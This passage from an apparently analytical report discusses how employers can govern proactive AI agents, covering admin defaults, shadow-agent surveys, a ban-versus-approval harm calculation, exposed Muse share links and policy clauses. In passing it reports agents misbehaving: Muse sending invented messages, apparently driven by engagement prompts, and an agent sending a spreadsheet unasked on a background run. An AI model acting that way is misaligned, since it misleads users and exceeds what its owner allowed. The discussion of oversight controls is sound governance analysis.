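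The default lets people create an agent but doesn't create one for them. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's guide for administrators, explains that each member has to set up a Dot and can have only one. The setting is called "Use dots" and is in the workspace's permissions and roles. Permissions from different roles add up, so a member can get access through one role even if another turns Dots off. An administrator who changes only the workspace default may therefore leave Dots on for some staff. OpenAI advises administrators to review members' actual permissions before and after the change.

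OpenAI planned to start billing on 18 November too, but Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) reports that the company postponed billing by eight weeks. The delay gives companies time to decide without paying, but it also removes a warning, because finance departments often notice a new service when the bill arrives. By January, employees could have been using Dots for two months.

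OpenAI was more cautious with workspace agents, which employees build for repeatable tasks. These were off by default for Enterprise customers at launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, so an employee who wanted one to post a weekly report would have needed an administrator to enable the feature. By contrast, an employee can now create a Dot, which looks for its own work, without asking anyone. Workspace agents also need a person's approval by default before they take actions that change something, although whoever builds the agent can change this requirement, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

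Between conversations, Dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, but this research is read-only (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). A similar limit would have stopped Dana's agent from sending the spreadsheet on a background run. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts. These limits make the default less risky than it first appears, but the employer still has to decide which apps a Dot may read.

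### The case for supplying an approved agent

Jamieson O'Reilly, who found the exposed OpenClaw control pages, thinks companies will deploy agents whatever the risks, and that the remaining question is "whether we can adapt our security posture fast enough to survive doing so", Krebs on Security reported. If he is right, a company that bans agents will end up with them anyway, without a record of what they do or a way to stop them. If it supplies an approved agent instead, it can choose which accounts the agent reaches and turn it off.

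Some evidence supports O'Reilly's expectation of demand. xAI said in September 2026 that thousands of organisations had adopted Grok Bot since its launch, and that the heaviest use was outside engineering. It gave examples from sales, recruiting, marketing and finance. xAI has an interest in making its product look popular, but the examples are plausible because those departments do a lot of routine work by email. They also handle customers' and applicants' personal data, so the people who most want an agent may be those whose work the agencies would exclude.

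Suppliers have answered the security objection with enterprise controls, such as Grok Bot's audit logs. OpenAI runs persistent agents similar to OpenClaw internally, with a sandbox, an automated reviewer, separate agent identities and monitoring. This is a useful example of a careful deployment, but OpenAI builds the software and employs specialists who can repair it, so its experience doesn't show that a consultancy with two IT staff could do the same.

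O'Reilly's prediction is also compatible with a temporary ban. Agents could become common across the economy while a particular bank keeps them out of its payments department for another two years. If security teams need time to adapt, as he says, a temporary ban might give them that time, but only if most employees obey it.

### How much unapproved use there is

Several surveys and reports suggest that many employees don't follow rules about AI. Two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools, according to *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026). The security company Reco found that four in five AI tools run without oversight from the IT department, according to *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026). Akamai's *Nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security* gives a lower figure, but it measures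 use instead of people or tools. Human Resources Director reports that 65% of organisations surveyed by Kiteworks, which sells data-protection software, had discovered employees using unapproved tools with sensitive company data.

These figures cover AI tools in general, so they include anyone who pastes a paragraph into an unapproved chatbot. That person has disclosed one paragraph, whereas a shadow agent can keep reading an employee's mail for months. Probably far fewer employees have a shadow agent than use an unapproved chatbot. Akamai, Reco and Kiteworks also sell products that address the problem they measured.

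Approval doesn't prevent leaks either. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 400 people responsible for IT security at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. Sensitive data had been exposed through AI tools in the experience of 47% of them. Among organisations that had suffered a data incident, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved. BlackFog, which commissioned the survey, sells what it calls an independent control layer for AI (McCague, 2026, *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools*).

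The 77% figure suggests that a company doesn't solve the problem just by choosing a supplier. It doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous, because employees probably use them more and a security team is more likely to notice a leak from a tool it knows about.

#### When an approved agent reduces the total harm

Supplying an agent has a cost that its advocates seldom mention, which is that many people who would have obeyed a ban will start using one. A simple calculation shows how much safer the approved agent has to be. It needs five quantities:

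- **u** is the number of employees who would use a shadow agent under a ban.
- **r** is the number who would still use one if the company supplied an approved agent.
- **a** is the number who would use the approved agent.
- **S** is the expected harm from each user of a shadow agent.
- **A** is the expected harm from each user of the approved agent.

Under a ban the expected harm is uS. With an approved agent it is rS + aA. Supplying the agent therefore reduces harm when

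A ÷ S < (u − r) ÷ a.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in a company of 1,000 would use a shadow agent despite a ban. If the company supplied an approved agent, 400 people would use it and 40 would keep using their own. To cause less total harm than the ban, the approved agent would have to do less than (100 − 40) ÷ 400, or 15%, as much harm per user as a shadow agent. Narrow permissions might achieve that, but a Dot with access to everything its user can open probably would not.

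The result changes if the company offers the agent only to the 100 people who would otherwise use their own. If 60 of them switch, the right-hand side becomes 60 ÷ 60, or 1. The approved agent then only has to be safer than a shadow agent. The calculation leaves out the value of the agent's work, which would justify offering it somewhat more widely.

AI use may be concentrated enough for this to work. In Akamai's data, the top 5% of users run AI at 12 times the rate of other staff (Schulze, 2026, *Shadow AI Is a Concentration Problem, and Broad Policy Misses It*). They would therefore account for about 39% of all use (0.05 × 12 = 0.60, and 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 0.39). Heavy AI users are not necessarily the people with shadow agents, but they are a sensible group to ask first.

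None of the published figures above shows whether a ban or an approved agent does more to reduce unapproved use. A company could test this by choosing two similar departments, counting the outside apps connected to work accounts in each, offering an approved agent in only one, and counting again after two months. The count would miss agents that read alerts on a personal phone, but it would do so in both departments.

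Until there is better evidence, most organisations should block proactive agents on work accounts by default and supply an approved one to a small group with low-risk work. People who already use their own should be among the first to get it. An organisation whose ordinary mail is highly sensitive, such as a hospital or a law firm, has good reason to block them for everyone, but it still has to look for agents that staff use without approval.

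### The exposed Muse chats

An employer that supplies an approved agent still needs rules for the ones it didn't supply. Human Resources Director reports that in October 2026 the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 links to material that Muse users had shared. Claroc opened a few hundred. Most were mundane, but one contained a workplace's holiday calendar for the year, showing which weeks each of dozens of employees would be away. Another contained a job candidate's notes for a confidential call with a leading AI company, including the company's contact and the meeting time.

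When someone shared a conversation, Muse created a page that anyone with the link could open, and the link never expired. The address combined the conversation's title with a random code that made it hard to guess, so the page was private only as long as nobody else saw the address. But when a person opened the page, commercial services that record internet domain lookups logged the full address. Those records are searchable, and Claroc's researchers found the links with a single query. The titles showed which pages might be worth opening.

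Claroc reported the problem to Meta on 8 October and published its findings ten days later. Meta paused the sharing feature while it reviewed the report. Claroc had no evidence that anyone had misused the pages, but it warned that such lists are useful for social engineering, in which a criminal tricks people into helping. For example, a fraudster could use the calendar to see when a manager is away and impersonate them that week.

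Someone had asked the agent to share the calendar, so it had not acted on its own initiative. Better judgement about what its user wanted would not have helped. A rule against public links might have helped, if the employee had known about it and followed it. The employer could not have switched the feature off, because none of the exposed material came from a company's own deployment of Muse.

An approved product can give an employer an off switch, though it may do less than expected. ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can turn off file sharing from a member's Library, where ChatGPT stores files. According to OpenAI, this prevents new shares, but people can still open files already shared. After a leak, someone would also have to remove the existing shares.

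### What a written policy must settle

A policy written for chatbots mainly covers what employees type in and what they do with the answer, so most of its clauses need rewriting for an agent that chooses its own work.

| Clause | In a policy written for chatbots | In a policy for proactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | None needed, because an employee starts every conversation | Which schedules and events may start an agent, and what it may do in each case |
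| Data | Do not paste in confidential information | Which accounts and folders the agent may read |
| Actions | Check the answer before using it | What the agent may never do, and what must stay a draft until someone approves it |
| Responsibility | The employee answers for how she uses the result | A named person answers for each agent, with a deputy for absences |
| Personal tools | Do not use a personal account for work | Do not connect a personal agent to work accounts, or let it read work alerts |
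| Incidents | Report any confidential information you pasted in | Stop the agent, keep its records, and report anything it did that you can't explain |
| Leaving | The company closes the account | Someone transfers or shuts down the agent and removes its access, memory, timers and shared links |

Employees may ignore even a well-written policy. An internal audit at the accounting network Plus More found staff using unregistered AI tools, according to *Human Resources Director*. Each clause of a policy should therefore have a matching technical setting where possible, and someone should check that the setting works.

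#### Triggers, data and actions

The clause on triggers could read: "An agent may start on a schedule that its owner has set. A message from outside the company may start an agent only if the agent cannot send, share or change anything during that run, except to save a draft." The policy should also cover triggers that the supplier, not the employer, has set. Muse, for example, has built-in prompts to engage its users, which one Meta employee blamed for its invented messages.

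A list of the data an agent may read is safer than a list of what it may not, because nobody can foresee every sensitive folder. OpenAI's new controls can exclude Outlook emails by sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to messages. But they would let through unlabelled emails, such as one from a customer writing about an illness. The policy should keep agents, even those that can only read, out of mailboxes that regularly receive such mail.

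The list of prohibited actions should include creating public links, a rule that would have covered the holiday calendar. A rule against pasting confidential information into a chatbot might not have covered it, because Muse can read a connected calendar without anyone pasting it in.

#### Who answers for an agent

The employee who created a personal Dot is the obvious person to answer for it. She should check what it does, respond to alerts and decide whether it should continue. That responsibility should not make her liable for a fault in the product or a setting her employer chose.

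The policy should require one named owner for each shared agent task, even if several people can edit it. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced team tasks, recurring jobs whose instructions several colleagues can update. The work then doesn't depend on one person, which OpenAI presents as an advantage, but everyone on the team may assume that someone else is checking the results.

#### Personal agents on work accounts

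This clause has to be specific, since an employee may not think that letting an agent read alerts on her own phone counts as connecting it to work. It should also cover forwarding work mail to a private address that an agent can read. An employer can't reasonably ban Muse from an employee's own phone, but it can let her receive work messages on it only if she keeps Muse from reading them.

Personal accounts can cause problems even while a company is bringing them under control. Some ChatGPT users have to move out of their personal workspace when their employer adds them to an Enterprise or Edu workspace with a verified domain. Since October 2026, OpenAI has given them seven days to prepare, a period administrators can't change. During that time, users can export a copy of their conversations. If an employee has been using her personal workspace for company business, the policy should tell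 her what to do with that copy.

#### Reporting incidents

Claroc withheld every name, title and link from its published findings, so a company couldn't tell from the report whether its own data was among the exposed chats. It would have had to ask its employees what they had shared through Muse. Under a strict ban, employees who had used Muse would have had to admit breaking the rules to answer truthfully.

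A company that wants honest answers should promise not to punish people who report a problem promptly, even if the agent was unapproved. It could begin with a month in which employees can declare their own agents without penalty. The company would then also know which employees to offer an approved agent.

Employees should report an agent's odd behaviour even when it does no harm, such as a draft addressed to the wrong client, because the agent might make the same mistake again and send the message.

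#### When the owner leaves

A company that supplied the agent can shut it down or give its work to someone else. Handing over a department's recurring work is easier with team tasks than with a personal Dot, because colleagues already have access to the instructions.

If the agent belongs to the employee, the company can cut off its access to work accounts but can't delete what it has already saved. Muse might still have a client's prices stored after its user has joined a competitor. The policy can require her to delete that information and confirm in writing that she has, but the company usually can't check.
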